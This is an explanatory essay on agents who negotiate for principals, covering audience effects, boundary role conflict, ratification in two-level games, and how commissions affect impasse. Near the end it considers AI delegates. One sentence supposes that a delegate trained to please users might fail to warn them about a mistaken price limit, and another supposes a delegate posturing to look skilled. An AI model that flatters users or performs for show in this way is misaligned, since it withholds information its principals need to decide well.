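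This structural effect can also benefit the constituents, because the agent asks for more when the other side is more willing to accept. A principal who sees a watched agent bargaining hard therefore can't tell from that alone whether the agent is using a real advantage or putting on a show. A McGraw Hill negotiation textbook treats visibility as a tactic. Negotiators who want to limit their own concessions can bargain in front of their constituents, so that the other side sees how hard it would be for them to back down. Those who want both sides to concede should keep audiences out.

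### Politicians who bargain in public

Politicians have an audience that is also their principal and controls their careers. King and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Legislators as Negotiators*, describe them as bargaining "in a bubble". Before 1970, the US Congress did not record most votes and prohibited broadcasts of committee hearings. By the end of the 1970s, it had opened all committee hearings and votes to the public. Supporters argued that openness would educate citizens and help them decide whom to re-elect.

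King and Zeckhauser think speeches for the cameras do only trivial harm. The Senate sat for an average of 6.6 hours a day in the ten years before it allowed television and 7.3 hours in the ten years after, though other things may also have lengthened its days. They worry more that being watched makes some deals impossible. Legislators often need to form temporary coalitions with unlikely partners, but letting voters see them compromise is politically risky. The people who follow a negotiation most closely also tend to be the most opposed to compromise.

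In an experiment by Lee Sigelman and colleagues, people said they wanted lawmakers to look after their long-term interests, but when they voted in a simulation, they favoured lawmakers who did what constituents wanted at the moment. This suggests that voters reward the wrong behaviour by their own standards. If so, better monitoring would make legislators more obedient but not necessarily better at serving voters.

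Public negotiators may also be tough because their side chose tough people. King and Zeckhauser place politicians on a line from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and assume that negotiations end halfway between the two negotiators. If the left sends someone at 0.4, the right can get a result of 0.6 by sending someone at 0.8. More extreme negotiators get better deals but fewer of them. If P is the probability of a deal, Q its value to a typical party member and S the value of no deal, the member's expected payoff is

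PQ + (1 − P)S = S + P(Q − S).

The party should therefore choose the negotiator for whom P(Q − S) is largest. In King and Zeckhauser's example, a party whose median member is at 0.65 should choose someone at 0.75. Of 94 party leaders in Congress between 1901 and 1990, 70 were more extreme than their party's median, judging by their votes before they became leaders. The pattern fits the model, although parties may have had other reasons for choosing them. A hard line in public also isn't proof of posturing, since some of these leaders would presumably have bargained hard in private.

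*Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (Stasavage, 2004) extends the question to bargaining between governments. Campaigners often demand that international organizations negotiate as openly as national parliaments supposedly do. In Stasavage's model, publicity makes it easier to hold officials accountable but can harm bargaining, because representatives may take hard positions to impress the public at home. He finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should publish their debates, and in the more recent dispute over opening meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers. These disputes are good evidence of who wanted publicity and why, but weaker evidence of how much publicity changes the deals that governments reach, because nobody can observe the same negotiation both in public and in private.

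Term limits can help test the career motive, because a legislator who can't run again has less reason to impress voters. In *Can loyal party members be flexible negotiators?*, Druckman, Parlamis and Burns (2022) recruited people online to play members of Congress negotiating a budget, and found that term limits made them less flexible. They measured flexibility as the percentage by which people moved from their positions on four issues. If career concerns mainly caused posturing, term limits should have made people more flexible.

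In the first experiment, some participants were told to be loyal to their party and others to be thoughtful, and their districts were either united or mixed in their views. Loyal participants were less flexible, particularly on the issues they cared about most. Whether the district was united or mixed made no difference. In the second experiment, everyone was told to be loyal, but some faced a term limit. Some were bipartisan coordinators, while others were whips, the party officers who keep members in line. Participants without a term limit moved further on the other side's preferred issues, and so did bipartisan coordinators.

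One explanation is that a term limit removes the need to work with the other party again, as well as the need to please voters. A legislator who will stay in Congress may concede now in the hope of getting something back later. The prospect of future business likewise lowered the demands of the imaginary lawyers in the licence-fee experiment. If this explanation is right, the wish to keep a working relationship outweighed the wish to look tough. But the participants had no real seats to lose, so the experiment shows how people think a legislator with a future would behave, and is weak evidence about legislators who face an election.

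### When watching is worth its cost

The reason to monitor agents is that some are disloyal or lazy, and the price alone may not reveal it. If Marta watches Karim, she can see that he accepted Jonas's first offer. The agent for the owner of the house in Ottawa may have invented a rival bid. If so, the owner might have prevented it by listening to the call.

The surveillance and face-saving experiments provide little evidence about this benefit, because they did not give agents a reason to cheat their principals. They measured how being watched affects negotiators who were probably trying to do well anyway, so they are bound to make surveillance look worse than it is for a principal with an untrustworthy agent.

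Monitoring should help most when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal can learn little from the result alone. The principal must also be able to recognize good bargaining. An experienced property investor who listens to an agent's calls may recognize a concession on the moving date as a clever trade, while a first-time seller may think the agent just gave something away. Posturing is likely to do more harm than monitoring does good when the principal can't judge the bargaining, the agent badly needs the principal's good opinion, and the best deal depends on candour about several issues.

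This reasoning makes politicians the hardest case. King and Zeckhauser point out that legislators often hold stronger views than the voters they represent, and that voters disagree among themselves, so voters have good reason to watch. But voters know little about most bills, and legislators depend on their approval. King and Zeckhauser think sports and literary agents need less monitoring because they earn more when their clients do. That is too optimistic for agents on a small commission, such as Karim.

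An agent may still posture when the principal is out of the room. In Fingleton and Raith's model, agents posture because the principal learns how they bid, so an agent who expects the principal to read a full transcript later has much the same reason to bid boldly for show. A principal who wants candid bargaining would have to see only the result, or let someone with no say in the agent's future check the record for dishonesty. An AI delegate's user may have a complete transcript, but that would encourage posturing only if the delegate behaved as though it wanted to look skilled.

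Private negotiation can also benefit both principals at other people's expense. Governments begin World Trade Organization disputes with private consultations, and evidence suggests that states settle more readily in private. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade in the disputed products, argues that this privacy lets the two governments make deals that hurt other countries. Those countries have an interest in open negotiations even when both governments prefer privacy.

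## Negotiating with one's own side

A representative needs agreement from both the other side and the principal. Suppose Marta has told Karim to accept nothing under €270 for the bicycle. Jonas shows him an advertisement for an equivalent one at €260 and says he won't pay more than that. Jonas now expects Karim to lower the price, while Marta expects him to hold firm. Researchers call this boundary role conflict, meaning that the agent faces incompatible demands from the other side and its own. Karim can let Jonas leave or try to persuade Marta to accept less. The second option is intraorganizational bargaining, the agent's effort to change what its own side will accept.

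Both ideas come from *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, the 1965 book in which Richard Walton and Robert McKersie treated the bargaining inside each side as a separate process from distributive and integrative bargaining. McKersie had to study this internal bargaining secondhand. According to Walsh's account for MIT's business school, McKersie asked Seymour Kahan of the United Automobile Workers if he could sit in on the union's internal deliberations during its negotiations with International Harvester. Kahan refused but agreed to talk to him after each meeting. A union has good reason to keep such meetings closed, since anyone in the room learns what it would settle for.

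In *Boundary Roles*, Druckman draws on Walton and McKersie's account to derive two tasks for the agent, who has to watch the other side for signs of movement and its own side for signs of what that side wants. Members of a delegation may also disagree among themselves about what they want. In *Stages, Turning Points, and Crises*, Druckman found that when Spain and the United States negotiated over military bases in 1975 and 1976, poor coordination within a delegation intensified the conflict and high-level meetings eased it.

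### The cycle of distrust

In 1976 the psychologist J. Stacy Adams described how boundary role conflict can make itself worse. *The Group and What Happens on the Way to "Yes"* (Ancona, Friedman and Kolb, 1991) summarizes his "cycle of distrust".

The officer gets on well with the company's negotiators, perhaps because they are close to a trade between shift patterns and pensions. Members notice the friendliness and suspect she has switched sides. They begin to monitor her, for instance by demanding reports and insisting on approving every offer. Now she can't try out an idea, or respond to one, without asking permission, so she comes back with a worse agreement than she could have reached if they had left her alone. The members, who expected better, conclude that they were right to distrust her and watch her more closely next time.

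Nobody in this story has to be disloyal. Looking for an integrative deal can be enough to start the cycle.

Frey and Adams had already tested part of the argument in *The Negotiator's Dilemma*, a 1972 experiment on simultaneous conflict with an opponent and with constituents. Negotiators whose constituents distrusted them bargained harder. This supports the link between suspicion and inflexibility, but not the claims that friendly dealings arouse suspicion and that poor results deepen it.

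The best evidence on this comes from three American labour negotiations in the late 1980s, which Ancona and colleagues studied and gave invented names. In each, negotiators from both sides had been trained in "mutual-gains bargaining", a form of integrative bargaining in which the two teams explain their interests and brainstorm together. Constituents distrusted it. At "Northwest", a member of the union's advisory group complained angrily to the lead union bargainer that the group was pointless if negotiators could go into new areas without its approval. The company's president and senior managers often rejected new ideas too. At "Southwest", top managers and union leaders quickly rejected tentative agreements when they heard of them. Halfway through, under pressure from constituents, the lead bargainers took back control from the subcommittees where the two sides had been working together.

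Northwest reached an agreement on time, while Southwest ended in impasse and a three-week strike. Monitoring alone doesn't explain the strike, since Northwest's constituents also interfered, and Southwest's corporate headquarters and the union's national leadership had both resisted the new approach. But in both cases constituents reacted to cooperation much as Adams said they would.

Butler (1985), in *Effects of Contextual Factors on Bargaining Decisions of Experiential Group Representatives*, found evidence that monitoring can hurt results. In the study, 486 students worked in small groups to decide how much various criteria should count towards their grades. Each group then sent representatives to a "congress" that made a joint decision. Contrary to Butler's prediction, congresses followed their constituents' wishes less closely when the constituents were watching.

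Butler's explanation is that observed representatives could share the blame with their members. Members who disliked what they saw could have sent a note or replaced their representative, so their silence looked like consent. Representatives who met in private had no such excuse when they returned to a group they would work with for weeks. Butler didn't test this explanation. His representatives were also merging several groups' preferences rather than facing an opponent, so the finding provides little evidence about concessions.

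Tight control may also reduce the other side's trust in an agent. *Free to Be Trusted?*, a study of 119 relationships between buyers and suppliers, found that suppliers' representatives put more trust in purchasing managers who had more freedom to interpret their role. This may be because a manager who needs permission for everything can't promise much. The trust could also come first, if companies give more freedom to managers who get on well with suppliers.

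### Public conflict and private talks

The most direct way out of boundary role conflict is to lower the principal's expectations. Karim can show Marta the advertisement for €260. *A reformulation of the intraorganizational bargaining process*, a doctoral dissertation, describes constituents putting pressure on the negotiator while he tries to bring their expectations into line with his own. In its simulated labour negotiation, strong accountability moved negotiators with low self-esteem towards their constituents' position but had little effect on those with high self-esteem. Training in how to bargain with one's own side seemed to reduce the pressure. However, the experiment measured what negotiators decided to aim for, not whether they changed their constituents' expectations.

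Union and company negotiators have also traditionally relied on theatre. Typically, according to Ancona and colleagues, each side opens with a long list of demands, many of which later "fall off the table". The chief negotiators are aggressive in front of their teams and more open in private "sidebar meetings". They then have to persuade their constituents that whatever they settled in those meetings is the best deal available.

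*Off the Record* (2007), a practitioner's account published by ICSOM, an association of American orchestra musicians, explains why the private meetings are useful. Only one or two people from each team attend. They can give confidential reasons for a position, or suggest something they may have to withdraw, without anyone accusing them of going back on their word.

In *Front stage, backstage* (1994), based on his fieldwork with labour negotiators, Friedman argues that the public part of negotiation matters too. He compares negotiators to actors performing for teammates, constituents and opponents, who expect them to be leaders, representatives and adversaries. On the front stage they demonstrate skill, loyalty and dedication, while backstage the lead bargainers can talk candidly. This lets the two sides reach an understanding in private while they continue to fight in public. Friedman thinks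 reforms that ignore these benefits are bound to fail.

A third negotiation that Ancona and colleagues observed, at "Eastern", supports his view. The union's members insisted that their team present a list of demands. The team knew this went against its training and told management it was "just doing this for our members". The two sides never returned to the new method, although they did reach an agreement.

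When a representative acts tough in public but negotiates privately, constituents don't see how the deal came about. The act may also keep their expectations high, because a representative who has just called an offer an insult will find it awkward to recommend a similar one a week later. If constituents find out about the private meetings, they have a better reason to distrust the representative than friendliness toward the other side.

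A team can also divide the roles, so that one person shouts at the other side and another explores trades with it. In a 1992 article on labour negotiations, *Differentiation of Boundary Spanning Roles*, Friedman and Joel Podolny questioned the assumption that anyone who deals with outsiders must suffer the whole conflict, since different people can handle different kinds of contact. The division can go wrong if the people who learned what the other side needs have no say in the final deal. At Southwest, the lead bargainers who took over had not worked in the subcommittees, and the subcommittee members felt isolated and angry.

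### How constituents choose and judge representatives

An agent who tells constituents that they expect too much is taking a risk. *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation*, a thesis reporting three studies, found that people favour representatives whose offers match their own expectations. The first study used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Constituents preferred representatives who proposed roughly what they had in mind. They also rated these representatives more highly after the negotiation and were more likely to rehire them, whatever the outcome.

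It made no difference whether an offer was above or below what the constituent expected, so these constituents were not simply rewarding toughness. They also did not learn from experience to overcome the bias. The thesis attributes the bias to naive realism, the tendency to assume that you see things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must be mistaken. A client may have some excuse for discounting a single result, because a good offer can fail by bad luck, but that excuse weakens as results accumulate.

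Voters in another experiment did favour hard bargainers. PsyPost describes a game in which groups of players acted as countries, each expected to give half its money to a climate fund. Generous countries could make up for stingy ones, but if the average fell short of half, everyone had to give back what they had kept. Players campaigned to be their country's negotiator, and two compatriots could vote a negotiator out. Voters preferred negotiators who used extortion, holding back their own contributions so that other countries had to pay more. These voters stood to gain from such a negotiator as long as the other countries gave in, so their choice may have been shrewd rather than biased.

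In either case, a representative who wants to keep the job has a reason not to disappoint the people who decide. Karim might hold out for €270 even though he knows Jonas will leave, because Marta would blame Jonas for the failed sale but Karim for telling her that her bicycle is worth less.

### Clients who ask an AI first

Clients now often get their expectations from a chatbot. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, from November 2026, reports lawyers' complaints that AI makes cases harder to settle. They say it gives clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and clients second-guess their lawyers more often. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) describes an Ohio firm where some clients announce the outcome they expect based on AI answers, even when it contradicts legal advice. That firm and one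 in Ontario now discuss AI with new clients and cover it in their engagement letters.

In a survey by the legal software company Clio, nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46 per cent said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, cites these figures and describes clients who send him 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. A chatbot might encourage someone charged in Kansas by citing a ruling from Tennessee. It may also lack a fact that the client never thought to mention. A business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract may get an accurate account of the relevant clause, but a lawyer would also want to know what she told the supplier when she heard about the delay. A better chatbot will cite rulings from the right state,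 but it will still lack that information unless it asks her.

If clients judge lawyers by how well their offers match expectations, a chatbot that raises those expectations makes an honest lawyer look timid. But the evidence that AI prevents settlements comes from lawyers, who may dislike being questioned, and nobody has compared settlement rates for clients who use AI and clients who don't. Some of the questioning may be justified, because a lawyer can have personal reasons to settle early and a client who knows little law has had few ways to check. AI can also help lawyers lower clients' expectations. Grippa (2025) writes in *AI and mediation*, from experience as a mediator, that clients are more likely to listen to a settlement value when it is supported by data than when it is only someone's opinion.

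### An agent that only follows instructions

An AI delegate could avoid boundary role conflict by never questioning its principal. Suppose Marta uses one instead of Karim, at no charge, and gives it the same limit of €270. Jonas shows it the advertisement and offers €230. The delegate refuses, as instructed, and Marta sells to the shop for €30 less than Jonas offered, only because the delegate did not message her.

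Marta also loses what the delegate learned about the market. Unless it tells her, she will probably treat the next buyer's offer the same way. An agent who passes on what the other side says gives the principal a chance to correct a mistaken limit. This benefit depends only on what the agent knows.

However, the delegate should not accept €230 on its own initiative. Marta may love the bicycle and prefer to keep it unless someone pays €270. In that case her limit is realistic and the delegate has misunderstood her. Only she can say whether that is so. She needs the advertisement, the offer and perhaps an estimate of the chance that anyone will pay more.

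Marta would have to treat the same advice from Karim with more caution, because his commission might lead him to call €270 unrealistic even if another buyer would pay it. Since an honest warning and a self-serving one can be worded identically, she can ask for the evidence behind it or get a second opinion, as the lawyers' clients are doing with their chatbots. A delegate with no commission lacks Karim's motive to persuade her to accept less. It could still fail to warn her if its developer trained it to please users and those users, like the constituents in the thesis, preferred delegates that agreed with them.

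Another question is how often an agent should report. Ancona and colleagues found that negotiators who told constituents about every new idea would spend all their time in meetings, while those who came back at the end with a radical proposal risked rejection. They suggest that a team could agree on limits with its constituents and then stay within them. Marta could let her delegate discuss any combination of price and child seat, as long as it tells her at once if a buyer gives it reason to think her limit is wrong. She would be well informed without having to approve every offer, the kind of control that made the union officer inflexible.

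## Ratification and two-level games: how the need for approval changes a deal

An agent who needs permission for every offer can hardly bargain, but most agents who represent a group need its approval at least for the final deal. Union members vote on a tentative contract, a legislature votes on a treaty, and a client signs the settlement. This approval, called ratification, gives constituents a veto, and negotiators start adjusting to that veto long before anyone votes.

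### Two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. A national leader plays at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with party leaders, ministries and interest groups at home. A promise to raise energy prices may be sensible at the first table but disastrous at the second. Putnam drew on Walton and McKersie's work on unions, and meant the idea to cover labour contracts and coalition governments as well as treaties.

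Ratification in this sense doesn't require a formal vote. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Constituents can only accept or reject a deal, because any amendment reopens the talks, so they have to compare it with no deal rather than the deal they would have liked.

The win-set is the set of deals that a group of constituents would ratify. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A's constituents will reject anything under 40 and B's will reject anything under 30, so A can get between 40 and 70. If the negotiators settle in the middle of that range, A gets 55. Now suppose A's constituents demand at least 60. The range shrinks to between 60 and 70, and the middle moves to 65. A gains 10 units because deals that give it less than 60 can no longer pass. But if A's constituents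 demand 75, the two sides need 105 units between them and no deal exists.

A's minimum can rise in this way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nine delegates vote on A's deal, ranked from lowest to highest by the least they would accept. The fifth wants 40, the sixth 60 and the ninth 75. A's negotiator then needs 40 under majority rule, 60 under a two-thirds rule and 75 under a unanimity rule. *Involuntary defection in two-level games* (Iida, 1996) uses ratifiers of this kind, each with a minimum that their country must receive, so the one in the middle decides under majority rule. The US Constitution lets 34 of the 100 senators block a treaty. Putnam thinks that this helps American negotiators bargain but makes other countries warier of dealing with them.

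Win-sets also depend on how much constituents would suffer without a deal. A worker whose partner also earns a wage can better afford to strike than a sole breadwinner, and so can turn down more contracts.

Disagreement among constituents can make a win-set larger. Imagine 100 voters and two possible treaties. If 45 voters would accept only the first treaty, 45 would accept only the second and 10 would accept either, both treaties can pass with 55 votes. If 90 would accept only the first and 10 would accept either, only the first can pass. Putnam thinks such divisions made agreement possible at the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted what foreign governments were demanding and used the foreign pressure to get its way.

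Putnam distinguishes between voluntary and involuntary defection from an agreement. If Karim agrees to sell Marta's bicycle to Jonas for €230 and then sells it to someone else for €240, he has defected voluntarily. If Marta refuses to sell for €230, Karim's defection is involuntary. Similarly, the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise about textile exports that Sato could not deliver in Japan. The prospect of future business discourages voluntary defection, but it doesn't help an agent whose principal rejects the deal. The other side can't always tell which kind of defection has occurred, because a negotiator who has changed his mind can blame his legislature.

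### Why tied hands can be a strength

The idea that a constraint can help a negotiator is older. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying he won't pay more is unconvincing, since any buyer would say so. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

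An agent with limited authority can achieve the same thing without a bet. If a company's directors have authorized $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, their agent can't offer more. This is an example of what political scientists call the Schelling conjecture, the claim that a negotiator gains from having to satisfy constituents at home, which depends on several conditions.

A limit helps a negotiator only if the other side can't get it removed. Schelling points out that if a buyer has bet a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Similarly, if the agent can telephone the directors to ask for a higher limit, the seller will tell him to do so.

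The other side also has to learn of the limit in time. An agent who conceals his instructions gives up flexibility for nothing. If a buyer and seller bargain by post, each may sign a binding commitment before the other's letter arrives, the buyer to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000. Neither can then change position to reach a deal.

Finally, the limit must leave room for a deal. If the seller could get $17,000 from somebody else, the directors' limit of $16,000 loses them a house they would have bought for $18,000. Schelling saw this risk in all his examples, including union officials who persuade their members that $2 an hour is within reach when management expects to offer $1.60. The officials may convince management that they can't accept less than $2, but they may also be unable to prevent a strike.

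A limit can meet all these conditions and still not change the deal. If A and B would have settled on 55 anyway, a minimum of 50 has no effect. Humphreys notes in *Strategic Ratification* that in most formal models, ratifiers affect the deal only if they would reject what the negotiators would otherwise have agreed. My simple assumption that negotiators meet in the middle of the range makes the conjecture look more reliable than it is.

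### Constraints on both sides, and constraints nobody can see

A smaller win-set can also exclude deals that the negotiator wanted. This is easiest to see when the two sides are choosing a policy rather than dividing a sum, as in a 1997 model by Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff. Suppose the current tariff is 20 per cent and a president wants to lower it to 5 per cent, but a foreign government that wants no tariff would get the president down to 2 per cent if no legislature had to approve the deal. A legislature that refuses to go below 5 per cent helps the president hold out for 5. One that refuses to go below 15 per cent leaves the president worse off than having no legislature to satisfy, because 15 per cent is further than 2 per cent from what the president wanted.

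Often both negotiators have constituents to satisfy. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that if one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained side does better than if neither had a constraint, and the other does worse. But two groups of constituents can easily demand more in total than there is to divide. In the division of 100 units, A's constituents could safely raise their minimum from 40 to 60 if B's stayed at 30, and B's could safely raise theirs from 30 to 45 if A's stayed at 40. If both raise them, the minimums add up to 105 and no deal is possible.

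Tarar found that the opposite of Schelling's conjecture can occur when one side is unsure about the other's constraint. Putnam gives one reason why a constraint might then hurt the side that has it. Suppose A offers B 40 units, and no deal is worth 30 to B. If B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A's constituents will vote the deal down, the offer is worth only 38 to B, and A would have to raise it to 42.5 to make it worth 40. B therefore also has a reason to exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer.

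A negotiator therefore wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal will certainly be ratified and that a slightly less favourable one will not. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent a senator to Germany and discussed his political problems at length with Chancellor Schmidt. He convinced Schmidt that Congress made it impossible to free oil prices immediately, but that he could do it by 1981.

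Humphreys also objects that most of the earlier models leave constituents no chance to act strategically. Constituents who expect negotiations to resume may reject a deal they like in the hope of a better one. In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and a ratifier who prefers any deal to none has to approve the result. All three lose something by waiting, but some lose less than others.

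Suppose two negotiators are dividing $100. The first to make an offer values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now, and the other values it at 80 cents. Without a ratifier, Humphreys's formula gives the second negotiator about $29. If a ratifier receives a small share of whatever the second negotiator gets, and values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents, the first negotiator has to offer the second about $66, because the ratifier is willing to wait for a better offer. A ratifier who gets nothing from either side's offer has no reason to wait, so the offer stays at $29. Constituents can therefore strengthen their negotiator even when they badly need a deal, provided they are patient and have a stake in the result. But when the negotiators are very impatient and the issues are hard to divide, the effort to satisfy a ratifier can leave both negotiators worse off.

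### Evidence from diplomacy

Diplomats do use the tactic. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further concessions would endanger ratification. It is harder to show that such warnings win better terms. Meunier and colleagues argue that the European Union often succeeds in trade negotiations with the United States because its unusual institutions give its negotiators bargaining power. That fits Schelling's conjecture, but the EU's very large market would also give its negotiators leverage under any voting rule.

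The condition that the other side know about the constraint is often not met. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied international crises, reported that governments seldom tried to assess an opponent's internal politics and did it badly when they tried.

Constraints can also be too tight to allow a deal. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one capital or the other rejected them for domestic reasons. In Putnam's view, war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

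Negotiators who see that the other side might not get a deal approved sometimes help it win approval. In 1977 the IMF's negotiator consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders directly, then revised the Fund's proposal to emphasize long-term investment and recovery while keeping its short-term demands.

### When union members vote no

Contract votes provide better numbers. *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (Simkin, 1967) reported how often American union members rejected agreements their negotiators had made. Simkin directed the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, whose mediators recorded at least one rejection in 8.7 per cent of their active cases in the 1964 fiscal year. The figure rose every year, to 14.2 per cent in 1967, or 1,019 of 7,193 cases. The rate for all contracts was much lower, because these were difficult negotiations that needed a mediator at the table.

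In about 62 per cent of the cases where members rejected an agreement between mid-1965 and mid-1967, they stayed at work and later accepted the same agreement or a modified one. We would expect this if many of them were holding out for better terms, as Humphreys's ratifiers do, rather than preferring no contract. But Simkin also counted 507 strikes that would not have happened if members had accepted the first settlement their negotiators reached.

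Members rejected first contracts about half as often as renewals and reopened contracts. Putnam's reasoning suggests this may be because workers who have never had a contract have more to lose from going without one, but Simkin did not test this.

In 1947 Congress told the mediation service to encourage secret ballots on employers' last offers, because many people believed union members were less militant than their leaders. Simkin's figures seem to show the reverse, but they cover only deals the leaders had accepted, so they can't show how often members would have accepted an offer their leaders turned down.

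These rejections also show that negotiators can badly misjudge what their own side will accept. As Putnam notes, negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never propose a deal that would fail. The officers in Simkin's cases worked with the people they represented, and some still lost the vote by three to one.

Putnam warns that a strike vote can strengthen a negotiator's position but make members harder to satisfy afterwards. More than 50,850 nurses in British Columbia took part in a strike vote in May 2026, and 98.2 per cent of them backed job action, according to Global News' *B.C. nurses reject tentative agreement with health employers*. Their negotiators reached a tentative agreement on 22 May, but 67 per cent of voters rejected it in June, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. nurses vote 67 per cent to reject tentative deal* (2026). The votes fit Putnam's pattern, though the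 nurses may simply have disliked the deal.

Their refusal did not move the employer far. *BC Nurses' Union disappointed by binding arbitration decision on wages* (Omid, 2026) reports that nurses began job action on 2 July and that, by the union's account, the provincial government refused to go beyond its own bargaining mandate. Both sides went to binding arbitration, and in November the arbitrators awarded raises of 3 per cent a year. The union had sought 8 per cent. This doesn't prove that voting no was a mistake, because the relevant comparison is with the May agreement, not the union's demand. But although the nurses had proved that their negotiators were constrained, this was of limited use against a government that said its own negotiators were constrained too.

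In early December 2026, about 83 per cent of the City of Portland Professional Workers Union voted against a tentative agreement, according to OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026). The strike was then in its 25th day, according to the union's *CPPW members resoundingly reject City’s tentative agreement; strike continues into Day 25* (2026). In about a third of the strike cases in Simkin's data for which mediators gave the timing, the rejection came during the strike.

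### Limited authority and fear of defeat

Part of the advantage of tied hands comes from the bargaining situation itself. Suppose Marta is on a long flight, Jonas needs a bicycle before she lands, and her agent can show him an instruction to accept nothing under €250. Jonas should pay €250, because an equivalent bicycle would cost him €260. This holds whether the agent is Karim or a computer program, and whether or not the agent would mind losing the sale.

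Limiting a negotiator's authority also creates a structural risk of deadlock. In Roloff and Campion's laboratory experiment, accountable bargainers deadlocked less often when they had authority to settle. The experiment does not show that bargainers with less authority get better terms when they do settle.

An AI delegate could obey a limit perfectly and still struggle to convince anyone that the limit is real. If it can message Marta in seconds, Jonas will ask it to check with her. If it simply says she won't take less, he has no reason to believe it, since a delegate with no limit could say the same thing.

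Other constraints work only because the negotiator fears defeat at home. Schelling's union officials are convincing partly because management believes they would lose their positions if they settled for less. In the 1954 negotiations over Trieste, the weak Italian government warned that it could lose an election unless it got something, and the British negotiator recalled that this warning almost always worked. An agent with no office to lose can't make that argument about itself, but it can point out that its principal might lose office.

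A chief negotiator's fear of losing office can also prevent a deal that constituents would ratify. Putnam observes that the negotiator has a veto in practice, and may refuse an agreement that would break up the coalition keeping him in office. The same fear can help the other side if the public wants peace more than its leader does. Putnam thinks American discontent with the Vietnam War affected the terms of the agreement reached in Paris.

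Fear matters most when negotiators are unsure what their constituents will accept. Suppose a union officer thinks the members are equally likely to insist on 40 units or on 50. An offer of 45 has an even chance of passing, but an officer who expects to lose the next election after a failed vote will probably hold out for 50. An agent with nothing personal at stake could put 45 to the members and learn from their answer. Whether that is wise depends on how much a rejection would hurt the principal. Marta can turn down a price in a moment and let her delegate go on bargaining, while a union that votes down a contract may end up on strike.

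## Whether agents cause impasse or settlement

Agents can cause both impasses and hasty settlements, and which is more likely depends on how principals pay them, what they know and what they are allowed to do. A union officer who holds out for 50 units because a failed vote could end her career may cause an impasse that neither side's constituents wanted. Karim, who would rather take €220 for Marta's bicycle than haggle for another hour, settles too quickly.

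An impasse harms the principals only if there was a bargaining zone. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, add that a party may prefer no deal even when there is one, for instance to show other buyers that it is tough. They call an impasse "wanted" if both sides prefer it, "forced" if only one does and "unwanted" if neither does. In their survey, 29 per cent of people's most recent negotiations had ended without agreement. Asked about their latest impasse, 17 per cent of people described it as wanted, 39 per cent as forced and 44 per cent as unwanted. These are one side's recollections, and people can easily be wrong about what the other side wanted.

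An agent may prefer an impasse even when the principal would rather settle. For example, a literary agent might turn down a low advance so that publishers don't expect low prices from his other writers. This helps the agent but not the writer whose book goes unpublished. To judge whether an agent caused a harmful impasse, we therefore have to ask whether the principals would have had a bargaining zone if they had negotiated directly.

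### Fees and the bargaining zone

Karim's commission shrank the bargaining zone for Marta's bicycle, and a commission can also eliminate the zone. Suppose the owner of a house must end up with at least $200,000 and a buyer will pay up to $210,000. If the owner pays an agent 6 per cent, the lowest price she can accept is $200,000 ÷ 0.94, or about $212,766, which is more than the buyer will pay. Any commission above about 4.8 per cent has the same result. Making the buyer pay the 6 per cent doesn't help, because the buyer could then offer at most $198,113, which is less than the owner needs.

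Bargaining zones this narrow may be common. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an estimate of around 5 per cent for car purchases, compared with 72 to 100 per cent in some popular negotiation exercises. A commission that would hardly affect a classroom exercise could therefore prevent a real sale.

In *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, Max Bazerman and colleagues found that agents raise both prices and the rate of impasse in property sales. They also tested mediators, who did not affect the price, so the mere presence of a third person is probably not why agents raised it. However, mediators differ from agents in more than their fees, since they don't take sides and they leave the principals to decide what to offer.

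A higher selling price also doesn't mean that the seller is better off. If an agent gets $212,000 for a house that the owner could have sold herself for $205,000, a 6 per cent commission leaves her with $199,280.

In another study, Bazerman and colleagues found that the agent's negotiated commission was a smaller percentage of the price when the bargaining zone was narrower. This makes sense for an agent who earns nothing unless there is a sale. At 4.5 per cent, the owner of the house needs only $209,424, so the sale can go ahead and the agent earns about $9,400 instead of nothing. But an agent can make this concession only if he realizes that the zone is narrow and his firm lets him cut the fee.

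A fee shrinks the bargaining zone only if the owner owes it for this particular deal and not for her alternative. Suppose her alternative is another buyer's offer of $200,000, and she owes the agent 6 per cent whoever buys the house. That offer is then worth only $188,000 to her, so she can still accept $200,000 from the first buyer.

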